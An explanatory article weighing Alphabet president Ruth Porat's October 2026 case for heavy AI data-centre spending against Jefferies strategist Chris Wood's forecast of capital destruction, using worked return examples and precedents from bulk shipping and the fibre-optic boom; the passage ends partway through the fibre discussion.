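# Ruth Porat's case for Alphabet's AI spending and the Jefferies warning of capital destruction (October 2026)

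## What did Ruth Porat say, and what was she answering?

On 12 October 2026, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, disagreed with a forecast that much of the money the industry is spending on artificial intelligence will never come back. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, had asked her about it in an interview at the magazine's Most Powerful Women Summit in Santa Barbara, California. Alphabet is spending about $200 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips for AI. The forecast came from Chris Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. He thinks the AI boom will most likely end in "massive capital destruction" (investments that never earn back their cost) in the United States, as cheap Chinese models take market share.

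Porat was chief financial officer of the bank Morgan Stanley before she joined Google in the same role in 2015. According to Fortune's profile page, *Ruth Porat*, she took her present title in September 2023 and also remained finance chief until Anat Ashkenazi succeeded her in July 2024. Hinchliffe (2026) writes in *Google's Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI's impact on communities* that she now leads Google's decisions about the physical infrastructure of AI. She therefore knows the numbers very well, but she was also defending a programme that is partly her own.

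This kind of spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which means money spent on assets meant to last for years. It includes new servers but not the wages of the people who maintain them. Alphabet's capex was $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. By June the top of the range was $190 billion. Lake (2026) reports in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* that Alphabet raised it again in July, to $205 billion, and that its shares fell more than 6% the next day. The fall suggests that others shared Wood's doubts.

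### The remark, whole and cut

Shontell wrote up the exchange five days later in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026). The article's one-line description, which link previews typically show, quotes Porat as saying, "It's illogical to say we're in a capacity-constrained position." A company is capacity-constrained when it has too little computing capacity to serve all the demand at current prices, as when a cloud provider turns away a customer because every suitable chip is busy. On its own, the quote reads as a denial that Alphabet is short of capacity, which would be a strange way to defend spending $200 billion on more of it.

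Lake, who reported the talk the same evening, quotes the rest of Porat's sentence, which ends, "and yet you can't drive a return on it." Porat calls it illogical to believe both that Alphabet cannot keep up with demand and that it cannot make money by meeting that demand. She accepts the first belief and rejects the second. Ending the quotation at "position" makes her seem to reject the first.

(Stopping a little later doesn't help much. Between the two halves Porat says that there is "such strong demand" for what AI can do, and a reader who stops there may take the demand as her reason for calling the talk of shortage illogical. It is her explanation of the shortage.)

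In the same conversation, Lake reports, Porat said that Alphabet remains "capacity constrained" as demand for compute grows. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Training the next version of Google's Gemini uses far more of it than answering one question in the Gemini chatbot.

### How the argument runs

Here is the argument in steps, with one that Porat left unspoken:

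1. Customers want more compute than Alphabet can supply. Porat named businesses, governments and Google's own platform as the places where the demand comes from.
2. They want it because it is useful to them. It gives them insight, and it improves the way businesses and governments work.
3. People will pay enough for something useful and scarce to cover the cost of making more of it. (This is the unspoken one.)
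4. So Alphabet can earn a return on the capacity it adds, if it does two things well. It has to add enough value for its partners to bring in "attractive revenue growth", and it has to deliver the compute efficiently.

The fourth step is much milder than the word "illogical". If a shortage without a return were a contradiction, the return would need no conditions. With the conditions Porat adds, she is closer to saying that the demand exists, but whether it becomes profit depends on what Alphabet can charge and what it costs Alphabet to deliver. That is reasonable, but it is less of an answer to Wood, who forecasts that American companies won't be able to charge enough.

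Her two conditions concern revenue and cost, the two parts of a profit calculation, and most of the terms used in the dispute relate to one or the other.

AI companies usually charge for the use of a language model by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. At $2 per million tokens, a model can read a 300-page novel of about 120,000 tokens for about 24 cents. Google can earn revenue this way and also by renting out computers through Google Cloud, its division that sells computing to other organisations. Large customers often sign contracts years ahead. Contracted revenue that the supplier has not yet delivered is its backlog, which company accounts call remaining performance obligations. Google Cloud's backlog was $240 billion early in 2026, according to CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained’*.

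Wood sees a threat to revenue from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the trained parameters. News reports often call them open-source. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, makes models of this kind. A company unhappy with the price of Gemini can download one and run it on rented chips, or pay a third party to do so. If the models are close enough in quality, buyers start to treat them as interchangeable and choose on price, and margins fall for every seller. Economists call this commoditisation.

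Porat's other condition, efficient delivery, is about cost, and most of the money is spent before the first customer arrives. Suppose a server costs $50,000 and lasts five years. The accounts spread that cost as a charge of $10,000 a year, called depreciation, which is the same whether the server works all day or sits idle. Utilisation, the share of installed capacity in paid or productive use, therefore matters. If 7,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are busy, utilisation is 70%, and revenue from those 7,000 has to cover the cost of all 10,000. Google has a way to control costs that most of its rivals lack, an AI chip of its own design called the TPU (tensor processing unit). It runs Gemini on TPUs, so it depends less on buying chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, at Nvidia's prices.

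### One company, or the whole country

Wood's forecast covers American AI investment as a whole, but Porat replied as an officer of Alphabet, about the demand that Alphabet sees. She could be entirely right about her own company even if other investors lose a great deal of capital.

Alphabet is a hyperscaler, one of a few companies that run very large data centres and rent them out or use them for their own products. Shontell's essay cites analysts' estimates that four hyperscalers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, will together spend more than $720 billion on capex in 2026. These companies are rich and have other businesses to support them. Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, are smaller firms without that support that rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. Shontell makes a similar distinction. She thinks Alphabet can afford its bets and would arguably take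 a bigger risk by not making them, while many less well-funded players are vulnerable.

Even Alphabet, though, spent more on capex in the second quarter of 2026 than its operations brought in. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, was minus $5.9 billion, the first negative quarter since the company went public in 2004. Capex was $44.9 billion, which implies that operations brought in about $39 billion.

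### More in 2027, and no peak in sight

Porat said Alphabet's capex will "increase significantly" in 2027, repeating what the company had already told investors. When Shontell asked whether spending across the industry had peaked, Porat said the buildout is still in its early phases relative to the economic value Alphabet thinks AI can eventually create. She said Alphabet sees "an opportunity that extends for quite some time". This leaves open when spending will peak, because an opportunity can last for decades after the heaviest construction is over, as it did with railways.

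Her other much-quoted line, "By the time you need it, it's too late," came in this part of the conversation, after Shontell asked what winning would look like for Alphabet. Porat talked about deploying AI responsibly and building for the long run. She described today's capex as a payoff from a strategy that began in 2016, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a turn from "mobile first" to "AI first". So the "it" in her line is long-term investment in general, and 2016 is the example of investing in time.

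Porat had made a similar argument before, to a different audience. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reported a 2025 talk in which she urged business leaders to adopt AI and warned them against "waking up too late" to find themselves behind in their industry. By October 2026 she was applying the same idea to building data centres, which costs much more to do early than adopting AI.

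Porat also told the audience that unless people together "fortify the downside risk" of AI, they will not get the chance to capture its upside. Brady (2026), in *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*, places the remark beside her comments on skilled trades, energy capacity and public trust. In that context, the downside is what AI might do to people and communities, and the backlash that could follow, rather than the risk that Alphabet's shareholders lose their money.

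### What she had said earlier in the year

The October remark is easier to judge next to two earlier appearances, because Porat had defended the same spending on rather different grounds.

In May she spoke to Brendan Vaughan, editor-in-chief of the business magazine Fast Company, in an interview published as *The New Rules of AI* (2026). Vaughan asked how anyone decides to increase spending as much as Alphabet had, with capex rising from around $30 billion in 2022 to nearly $200 billion. Her first principle was "You cannot miss platform shifts." A platform shift is a change in the basic technology that other products are built on, such as the move from desktop computers to phones. She acknowledged that growth on this scale should come with some anxiety and humility, but said missing the shift "would really be the error that we cannot make."

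Porat was more relaxed about returns in May than in October. Citing a lesson from Google's early days, she told Vaughan that a company can get a quick tactical win but fail to build anything that matters if it insists too soon on knowing exactly where an investment will pay off. That is an argument for spending before the return is visible. By October she was arguing that the demand comes close to implying the return.

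Porat recalled that about five years earlier, when Alphabet's leaders looked at how steeply its need for compute might grow, the question was "to what end can you use this level of compute". By 2026, she said, "We are compute constrained given the opportunity," and the biggest challenge was allocating what the company had. On her account, Alphabet invested out of conviction, and the shortage is evidence that the conviction was sound.

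However, some of the demand behind the word "constrained" comes from Google itself, and no outside customer is paying for it yet. When Porat listed in May who was competing for the scarce compute, she began with Google's internal needs, followed by private companies and the public sector. Pichai has since said that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has first claim on computing capacity for its frontier research, even though this can limit near-term sales at Google Cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). This internal use may earn a large return later through better models, but it is weaker evidence of a return than demand from paying customers.

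In the May interview, Porat also described "AI first" in 2016 as a decision to invest aggressively in what she called the full stack, which covers models, chips, research, and the use of all of these across Google's products. Some of this work began earlier. Google created its research group Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Porat said it had been investing in TPUs for more than a decade. This history is a better precedent for starting early than for the present scale of spending, since Alphabet made those earlier investments when its capex for a whole year was less than it now spends in a quarter.

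On 17 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, interviewed Porat at the Economic Club of New York, where she made the case for AI in terms of its benefits to the country. According to *Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism* (2026), a transcript of part of the talk, she said that AI could add about $4 trillion to American GDP over the next several years and that 80% of the small businesses that apply it are seeing higher revenue and profit. She called data centres a "job creator" and said that every job at one of Google's own centres leads to nine more elsewhere. Hinchliffe reports that she blamed any lack of electricity capacity on years of under-investment in the American energy system rather than on the rush into AI. She also paired upside with downside, as she would again in Santa Barbara, saying that if the upside is worth fighting for, there is a responsibility to protect against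 the downside.

None of this bears very directly on Wood's forecast, and the $4 trillion figure may even be consistent with it. That figure measures the whole economy's gain from AI. If cheap models pushed the price of AI towards the cost of running it, the small businesses in Porat's example would keep more of the gain, and the companies that paid for the data centres would keep less.

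## What does Chris Wood of Jefferies predict?

Wood expects American companies to lose much of the money they are spending on AI data centres, and his argument doesn't depend on the data centres standing empty. He has made the case mostly in *GREED & fear*, his weekly newsletter for Jefferies, where he also refers to himself as "GREED & fear". The most developed version is in the October 2026 issue of his quarterly, *Asia Maxima*, titled "Reverberating tremors". Shontell took the version she put to Porat from a Bloomberg report of 9 October.

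Investors listen to Wood partly because of his record. Austin (2025), in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*, credits him with spotting those two bubbles and the dotcom boom before many of his contemporaries. But these are only his successes, and judging his record would also require counting the warnings that proved wrong.

### From a risk to a base case

In November 2025 Wood told a conference in Kuala Lumpur that an "AI capex arms race" had been running since 2023, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. He said the big technology companies, which used to have few physical assets and a market each, were now buying heavy assets to compete in the same market. It was "completely unclear" to him who would make money from it. He discussed China mainly as a better place to invest, with more energy and more interest in practical applications. By February 2026,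 according to *AI Capex Returns Questioned as Big Tech Leadership Weakens*, Jefferies thought investors had only begun to question the returns.

Chinese competition became central to Wood's argument in June, when the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model. Wood wrote that he had heard from "more informed sources" that it was almost equal to Anthropic's models for corporate customers, at a quarter of the cost per token. Chip booms often end when manufacturers build too many factories, but ANI's *Jefferies Warns AI Malinvestment, Not Chip Supply, Could End Tech Rally* (2026) quotes Wood as seeing a bigger danger this time in a "sudden realisation by investors" that the hyperscalers and AI labs would never make a return. Malinvestment is economists' term for putting money into things that turn out not to be worth their cost.

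In early July, Wood wrote that the hyperscalers could face "massive capital destruction, or malinvestment" if the returns failed to appear. News Arena's *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback* (2026) quotes the newsletter. Later that month, after Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model, he dropped the condition. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) quotes him as writing that his "base case has always been" massive capital destruction in the US, with cheaper Chinese models taking the market share. The same note called China "a technological peer to the US in AI", a phrase he used again in October. Wood has "always" doubted the spending, but his argument that Chinese competition will cause the American losses is more recent, at least in these reports.

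Wood's July sentence is also ambiguous. He forecasts capital destruction "in market terms", and IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) takes him to mean a loss of value in the US stock market. That differs from data centres never earning back their cost. Alphabet's data centres could earn a decent return over ten years even if people who bought its shares at their peak lost a third of their money. Porat's reply addresses the data centres but not the share price. Wood's argument is also mostly about the data centres, so the question to test is whether they will earn back their cost, and a fall in share prices would not settle that.

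### The October argument

The October quarterly added the argument about credit. Long Yue (龙玥) describes it in detail in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”* ("Jefferies warns of a '2008 moment'"), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The argument can be set out in six steps. Each of the first five combines something that had already happened by October with something Wood expects, and the sixth is entirely a forecast.

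| Link | Already observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap models nearly match the best American ones | An estimate puts Kimi K3 at 95% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Few customers will pay much extra for the rest |
| Prices fall | The average price of a token has roughly halved since May | Prices will not recover |
| The AI labs cannot pay for their data centres | OpenAI and Anthropic are both losing money, according to Wood | They will not grow out of it |
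| Hyperscalers lose revenue they had counted on | The two labs account for about half of the largest cloud companies' backlog | The labs will pay less than they promised |
| Lenders withdraw | Hyperscalers are borrowing far more, at slightly worse rates relative to government bonds | Investors will refuse to fund more |
| Spending is reset | Nothing yet: analysts expect four hyperscalers' capex to rise from $723 billion in 2026 to $993 billion in 2027 | A large cut "at some point" fairly soon |

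The evidence gets thinner further down the table, and even near the top it needs careful reading. An average price can halve without any seller cutting its prices if enough buyers switch to cheaper models. That would still hurt the American labs, but through lost customers instead of lower prices, and they could still charge their remaining customers a premium.

The third step in the argument is the biggest leap. According to ServerNews' *Jefferies* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register, Wood argues in the Jefferies note that after Kimi K3 nobody can assume language models will ever be profitable, because token prices have collapsed. But revenue also depends on volume. If prices fall by 52%, Wood's figure, a lab can keep its revenue the same by selling a little over twice as many tokens. Whether it makes a profit then depends on how fast its costs per token fall, and better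 chips and software have been lowering those too. Wood's conclusion therefore also requires a claim about volumes and costs. He does make one about volumes, which is that the new usage is going to Chinese models.

The fourth link is open to question because a company that drops Claude for Kimi still needs chips to run it on, and may well rent them from Google. In June the newsletter gave a partial answer, saying that companies were moving their AI work out of the public cloud and onto their own servers. If that is happening on a large scale, the hyperscalers lose the AI lab that rented from them and don't gain its former customers. ANI attributes the observation to "AI feedback" that Jefferies had received, which is weak evidence for a forecast of this size.

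Wood has also somewhat changed his view of what will trigger the last two links. In July he expected the cycle to end when stock market investors lost patience, and thought the hyperscalers were unlikely to cut spending voluntarily. By October he expected the trigger to come from the credit market, because companies now needed other people's money to keep going. Meanwhile, other analysts raised their forecasts of the four companies' 2027 capex by $123 billion in about ten weeks, from the $870 billion the newsletter gave in late July.

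### How a full data centre loses money

In Wood's argument, the capital destruction comes through price and credit, and it can happen even with every chip in use. The shortage Porat describes would be a good answer if he were predicting overbuilding and idle chips, as people often assume from the phrase "capital destruction".

Suppose a hyperscaler buys a server for $50,000. It lasts five years and needs $4,000 a year for power and upkeep. An AI lab agrees to rent it for $20,000 a year, expecting to sell the tokens it produces for $25,000 a year. That leaves the hyperscaler $16,000 a year before counting the cost of the server. Then the price of tokens halves. The server is used as much as before, but its output now sells for $12,500 a year, so the lab can't keep paying $20,000 for long. It gives up the lease, and another tenant rents the server for $12,000 a year.

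The hyperscaler will accept, because $12,000 is well above the $4,000 it costs to keep the machine on. Over five years, though, it collects $8,000 a year after running costs, or $40,000 in all, on a server that cost $50,000. It has lost $10,000, plus whatever it could have earned on the money elsewhere, and utilisation was 100% throughout. (These numbers are invented. The point is that once somebody has paid for a server, it is worth running at any rent above its running costs, so a loss-making data centre can stay full for years.)

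### The comparisons with 2008 and 1997

Wood compares the hyperscalers' position with the American housing credit crisis of 2008. They are building data centres based on what their tenants have promised to pay, and the biggest tenants are burning cash. He writes that the hyperscalers have in effect made large loans without collateral to two borrowers. He thinks neoclouds are in more danger because they are in debt themselves.

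In both cases, a borrower can pay only as long as somebody else keeps providing money. Many American homeowners in 2006 could keep up with their mortgages only by refinancing, which worked until house prices stopped rising. A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep raising funds from investors, who will be less willing to invest if they think its product is becoming a commodity.

"Unsecured loan" overstates the risk, however, because when a lab stops paying, the hyperscaler still owns the building and the chips and can lease them to someone else. The analyst Nick Patience, in a note of November 2026, calls the hyperscalers the "landlords in all this", who collect rent whoever the tenant is. The loss is therefore the difference between the old rent and the new rent over the rest of the contract, which depends on the price of compute at the time. A default caused by low token prices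 would come when the new rent was also low, which supports Wood's case. The short life of chips supports it too, since a server that sits idle for a year has used up a fifth of its life.

He also sees circularity in the hyperscalers' profits. They invest in the labs, the labs buy compute from them, and when the labs' valuations rise, the hyperscalers record the gain as income. Wood calculates that over the four quarters to June 2026, the four largest hyperscalers' profits rose by $222 billion to $581 billion, while their "other non-operating income", which includes such gains, rose by $224 billion. On those figures, none of the growth came from the rest of the business, so a record profit is poor evidence that the spending is paying off. Nor is this evidence that the data centres lose money, since the companies are also absorbing a fast-growing depreciation charge for capacity that has only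 just opened.

Long Yue reports a second comparison, with Thailand in 1997. Thailand had grown very fast on borrowed money, and its "miracle" ended when creditors took fright, without any earlier disappointment about productivity. Wood's point is that a boom can end before it reaches a spectacular height if lenders stop lending. The comparison supports the fifth link in his chain, but it fits some companies better than others. Much of Thailand's debt was short-term and in dollars, so lenders could leave within months. The hyperscalers borrow long-term in their own currency, so their lenders can refuse new loans but can't easily recall old ones. That makes a slowdown in building more likely than a sudden collapse. A lab or neocloud that needs new funds every year is closer to Thailand's position.

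### Own the sellers, for now

Since 2023, Wood has advised investors to own the "picks and shovels", the companies that sell chips and equipment to the hyperscalers, and to avoid the hyperscalers themselves. His reasoning is that the sellers get paid whether or not the buyers' investment earns a return. He describes the result as a transfer of wealth from American technology companies to the chipmakers of North Asia. According to News Arena, the combined stock market value of South Korea and Taiwan roughly tripled between the start of 2023 and July 2026, from $3.2 trillion to $9.8 trillion. But the four hyperscalers did nearly as well, rising by about 180% in the same period. Picking the right seller mattered more. Wood owned Nvidia, and its shares had gained fivefold by the time he sold them in 2025.

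In June 2026 Wood bought more shares in makers of memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities. *Chris Wood boosts SK Hynix and Samsung bets* (2026) reports that he gave SK Hynix and Kioxia 4% each of his global portfolio and added to Samsung, while trimming Indian, American and Chinese shares. Wood's optimism about memory and his warning of malinvestment come from the same newsletter, and both are his own views, though the press tends to attribute everything to "Jefferies". The firm's technology analysts have a supporting role in the October quarterly, which uses their estimates of how much cloud revenue comes from the two labs.

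His reason was the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If tokens get cheaper, people will use so many more of them that demand for hardware rises. China Money Network's *China’s Cheaper AI Models Challenge Western Leaders in the Enterprise Market* (2026) summarises the June view as robust capex for the foreseeable future, with doubtful returns. Relying on the paradox is slightly risky for Wood, because a big enough rise in usage would also make data centres profitable for their owners.

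Wood's advice to own chipmakers rather than hyperscalers works only until his forecast comes true, because the chipmakers' income comes from the hyperscalers' capex, which he expects to be cut. On 28 July South Korea's stock index fell by nearly 11%, with Samsung and SK Hynix among the biggest losers. On 5 November an index of American chip stocks fell 12.2%, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026) ("Selling AI hardware has become the consensus of global investors"). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026) summarises a discussion later that month in which the investor Josh Brown recommended the reverse of Wood's trade, owning the hyperscalers and avoiding the chipmakers. Outlook Money's *Jefferies’ Christopher Wood Sees India As A Potential Winner* reports that Wood expects India to benefit when investors leave AI, though India was one of the markets he had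 trimmed in June to buy memory chips.

### What would prove him wrong

Wood wrote in July that "the key issue has always been one of timing", but he hasn't given a date. Without one, the forecast is hard to refute, and some readers pay it little attention. FT Alphaville, quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Yesterday's Alarmism is Tomorrow's Consensus*, described his notes as "a sum of all fears in one simple, easily ignorable package".

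The chain fails at the third link if OpenAI and Anthropic start paying their data-centre bills out of revenue while cheap Chinese models remain on sale. Another funding round wouldn't count, because it would only postpone the question of whether revenue can cover those bills. The chain fails at the fourth link if a lab defaults and the hyperscaler relets the capacity at a rent that covers the full cost. And if the hyperscalers spend about $993 billion in 2027, borrow what they need without trouble and then earn the money back, the predicted reset and capital destruction will not have happened.

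Governments could also break the first link by banning Chinese models. If a ban held, American labs might keep their prices up, and Wood's forecast would fail even if he were right about the technology. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in frontier AI, Wood suggested that a coordinated pause in the name of safety could use regulation to keep competitors out, particularly if a ban on Chinese open models followed. He also wondered whether the labs wanted a cartel because computing costs were becoming unsustainable or demand was levelling off. He offered no evidence about their motives.

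The autumn's news fits the later links in Wood's chain of predictions better than the earlier ones. Ifeng cites a November report from J.P. Morgan Private Bank that three large cloud companies had spent less than expected in the third quarter, and that analysts were raising their capex forecasts by the smallest margin since late 2023. Patience observed that investors seemed more worried about how companies would pay for the buildout, as Wood had advised, than about demand. Yet according to the same note, Microsoft and Amazon still couldn't add capacity fast enough, and Anthropic had $146 billion of liquidity to cover its commitments. If lenders pull back while the labs can still pay, some data centres won't be built, and those already running may earn more as a result.

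## Does a shortage of capacity show that the spending will pay?

A shortage of capacity doesn't by itself show that the spending will pay. If customers are queueing for compute today, a data centre that opens next month will probably fill up that month. Whether it earns back its cost depends mostly on the years after that, and today's queue is much weaker evidence about those years.

### What counts as a return

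For each year of a data centre's life, take the price of what it sells, multiply by the number of units sold, and subtract the cost of running it. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, so divide each year's sum by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting. The return is the rate r at which the discounted sums add up to exactly what the data centre cost:

cost = (p₁q₁ − k₁)/(1 + r) + (p₂q₂ − k₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (pₙqₙ − kₙ)/(1 + r)ⁿ

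Here p is the price, q the units sold, k the running cost and n the life of the asset in years. Finance textbooks call r the internal rate of return, and Keynes called it the marginal efficiency of capital in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. If r is higher than the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, the data centre is worth building.

A shortage is evidence about q, the number of units sold. If a unit is an hour of a chip's time, the data hall has a fixed number of hours to sell, and a queue of customers means it is selling nearly all of them. The shortage doesn't show what later prices or running costs will be, or how long the chips will last.

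In 1936 Keynes thought that most writers on the return on capital made roughly this mistake, counting what a new machine would add in its first year and ignoring later years. He argued that the return depends on capital's prospective yield and "not merely on its current yield", because equipment built today will later have to compete with newer equipment that produces the same thing more cheaply. He was writing about industry in general, but few machines seem to fit the description better than AI chips.

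### A hall that is always full

A hypothetical data hall costs $10 billion, lasts five years and is full the whole time. Its revenue is $4 billion in the first year and it costs $1 billion a year to run, which leaves $3 billion that year after running costs. The table shows revenue minus running costs for each year under three assumptions about prices, in billions of dollars, rounded.

| Yearly change in price | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total | Return |
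|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | about 15% a year |
| Down 10% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 11.4 | about 5% a year |
| Down 20% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 | a loss of $1.6 billion |

The owner breaks even if prices fall by about 14% a year. But if investors want a 10% annual return, prices can fall by only about 5% a year.

Utilisation is the same in every row. Even in the worst row, the hall covers its running costs in year five, so customers could still be waiting for capacity on the last day.

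The good hall and the bad one also look much alike at the start. With depreciation of $2 billion a year, the hall in the bottom row reports a profit of $1 billion in its first year and $0.2 billion in its second, and only then three years of losses. A company that keeps opening larger halls always has a lot of its capacity in the profitable early years. So when Lake reports that Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled in the second quarter, to $8.8 billion, that counts against the idea that prices have already collapsed, but it can't tell us which row Alphabet is in. (Cash gives a gloomier picture than profit at this stage, because the whole cost of a hall goes out before it opens. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, has both figures for the third quarter in the headline.)

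The price in the formula has to match the unit being sold. Wood's evidence is about the price of tokens, and a data centre can produce more tokens each year from the same chips as its software improves. If the token price fell by 20% a year while output rose by 15%, revenue would fall by 8% a year, and the return would be about 7%. A falling token price therefore hurts the owner of a data centre, but higher output can offset part of the loss.

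The life of the chips matters about as much as the price. If prices hold steady but the hall is worth running for only four years, the return drops from 15% to about 8%. If it is worth running for only three, the owner loses $1 billion. If prices fall by 10% a year, extending the hall's life to seven years raises the return from 5% to about 11%.

People who follow the industry disagree about how long chips stay useful. Fortune (2025) quotes Morrow, a specialist in value investing, who argues that chips are becoming obsolete faster because Nvidia now releases new ones every 12 to 18 months instead of every two years. The old ones still work but lose their economic value. However, Neural Foundry reports a talk in which Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at 100% utilisation.

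If so, Google's chips can stay useful well past the five years in the example, which is a real point in Alphabet's favour. But full use shows only that an old chip earns more than its electricity costs. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, makes this objection in a passage that DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes. He writes that inferring a long useful life from full booking "confuses physical utilization with value creation", and gives the example of airlines that keep old planes for the Thanksgiving rush and make very little on them. DSHR's Blog adds that old chips are valuable now because new ones are scarce. If that is right, Porat can't use the long life of old TPUs as independent support, because they are still in use partly because of the shortage.

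### How a shortage can arise at a losing price

A shortage means that demand exceeds supply at the current price. Someone selling $20 notes for $18 would soon run out of them, while losing $2 on each. A shortage of capacity is therefore evidence of profit only if the price covers the full cost, including the building and the chips.

A shortage of capacity usually does show that the spending will pay. LPE Project's *The Hidden Shortages of the Market Economy*, an essay hostile to sellers, argues that sellers must have set the price before the shortage high enough to cover their costs, or they wouldn't have offered the goods. If they then raise the price because the goods are scarce, the extra is a windfall. Porat needs very nearly the same argument, and it is reasonable to assume that the price covers costs when an established company sells an ordinary product.

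A seller may have reasons to accept less for a while, however. In *Why Do Firms Contrive Shortages?*, Haddock and McChesney (1994) ask why firms often let a queue form when they could raise the price until it disappeared. They answer that customers spend time learning to use a particular product, and that a firm may earn more in the long run by keeping those customers than by charging them all it can during a temporary shortage. They predict that such a firm will look after its loyal customers in the queue and mostly ignore casual buyers. This fits a cloud company well, because a customer that has built its software around one cloud can't easily leave, and one that has been driven off may not come back.

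In their account, the low price is an investment, and the firm could charge more if it wanted to. Other low prices don't cover the cost of serving the customer. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If a subscriber used only a quarter of the permitted amount, the company's gross margin was minus 25% at best, meaning that it spent at least $1.25 on serving the subscriber for each dollar of revenue. That estimate assumes that the companies' normal token prices are four times the cost of production, which the blogger considers implausibly generous. If the true ratio is lower, the losses are bigger.

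Low prices can't fully explain the demand. By the same account, OpenAI's subsidy was 1.75 times Anthropic's, yet business adoption of OpenAI's products had been flat while adoption of Anthropic's had soared. Businesses were evidently choosing on quality as well.

This affects Alphabet indirectly. When an AI lab sells subscriptions at a loss and rents computers from Google, Google may still be charging a good price. The lab's orders lengthen the queue like any other customer's, but some of that demand will last only while the lab's investors keep funding it. Porat's point that customers want compute because it is useful to them still holds, but they would probably pay less for it if the money had to come from their own revenue.

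### What happened to shipowners

Bulk shipping, which carries cargo such as coal and grain, has been through many shortages, and there are good records of what ships sold for afterwards. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), ships take several years to build, so the industry responds late to a jump in demand. Owners order ships when freight rates are high, but rates may have fallen by the time the ships arrive.

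Moutzouris and Nomikos (2019), in *Earnings yield and predictability in the dry bulk shipping industry*, compared ships' earnings with their purchase prices. When earnings were high relative to the price, they tended to grow less, or shrink, afterwards. Moutzouris and Nomikos found no consistent evidence that the extra return buyers required for taking risk varied over time. This suggests that when a ship was cheap relative to its earnings, it was because buyers expected those earnings to fall.

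*Sinking Ships*, a 2023 paper by the Oxford economist Doshchyn, found that in recessions, higher earnings, higher ship prices and more investment all went with lower later returns. Outside recessions it found no relationship. So a shipowner who is doing very well in normal times has no particular reason to expect either a poor or a good return on the next ship. This result is better for Porat than her critics might expect, but it doesn't let her infer from a shortage of capacity that Alphabet's spending will pay.

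Construction delays also help whoever already has capacity. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, modelled shipowners entering and leaving the business, using second-hand ship sales to estimate the model, and found that prices would be lower if ships took no time to build. Construction takes longest during a boom, when shipyards are busy, and the longer wait holds prices up. If data centres have to wait for power and chips, compute could stay scarce and expensive for longer than demand alone would suggest.

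Cloud computing differs from bulk shipping in ways that mostly favour Alphabet. Bulk shipping has many competing owners who sell each voyage on the spot market, whereas a few hyperscalers dominate the cloud and sell much of their capacity under contract. Ships last 20 to 30 years and chips about five, so excess chips would wear out much sooner, but their owner couldn't wait ten years for the market to recover.

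### The fibre-optic boom

The nearest precedent in technology is the American boom in long-distance fibre-optic cable, which began in 1997 and collapsed from 2000. It also started with a real shortage. In 2010 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who had studied internet traffic at AT&T during the boom, gathered network engineers' recollections. Lee (2010) reproduces his summary in *RE*, a reply on the engineers' mailing list. Traffic shot up in 1995 and 1996, and growth slowed in 1997 partly because the networks were full. Equipment makers did not yet have machines that could carry the traffic, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. A rush of new capacity followed in 1997 and 1998, and outsiders took it as confirmation of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

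By then, traffic was roughly doubling every year. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a talk from 2002, sets out what happened between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001:

- Companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold.
- New equipment, which sends many colours of light down one strand at once, raised what each fibre could carry about a hundredfold.
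- Potential capacity therefore grew about 500 times.
- Demand grew about four times.

A careful investor could have worked out the last number in advance from figures that Odlyzko and a colleague published in 1998. At the end of 1997, the internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing at 100% a year. Private data lines used 45% and were growing at 40%, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing at 10%. At those rates, total bandwidth use would almost exactly quadruple in four years. Meanwhile, the telecoms analyst Jack Grubman was telling investors that bandwidth "will be chronically scarce" and that companies which owned it were good value at any price.

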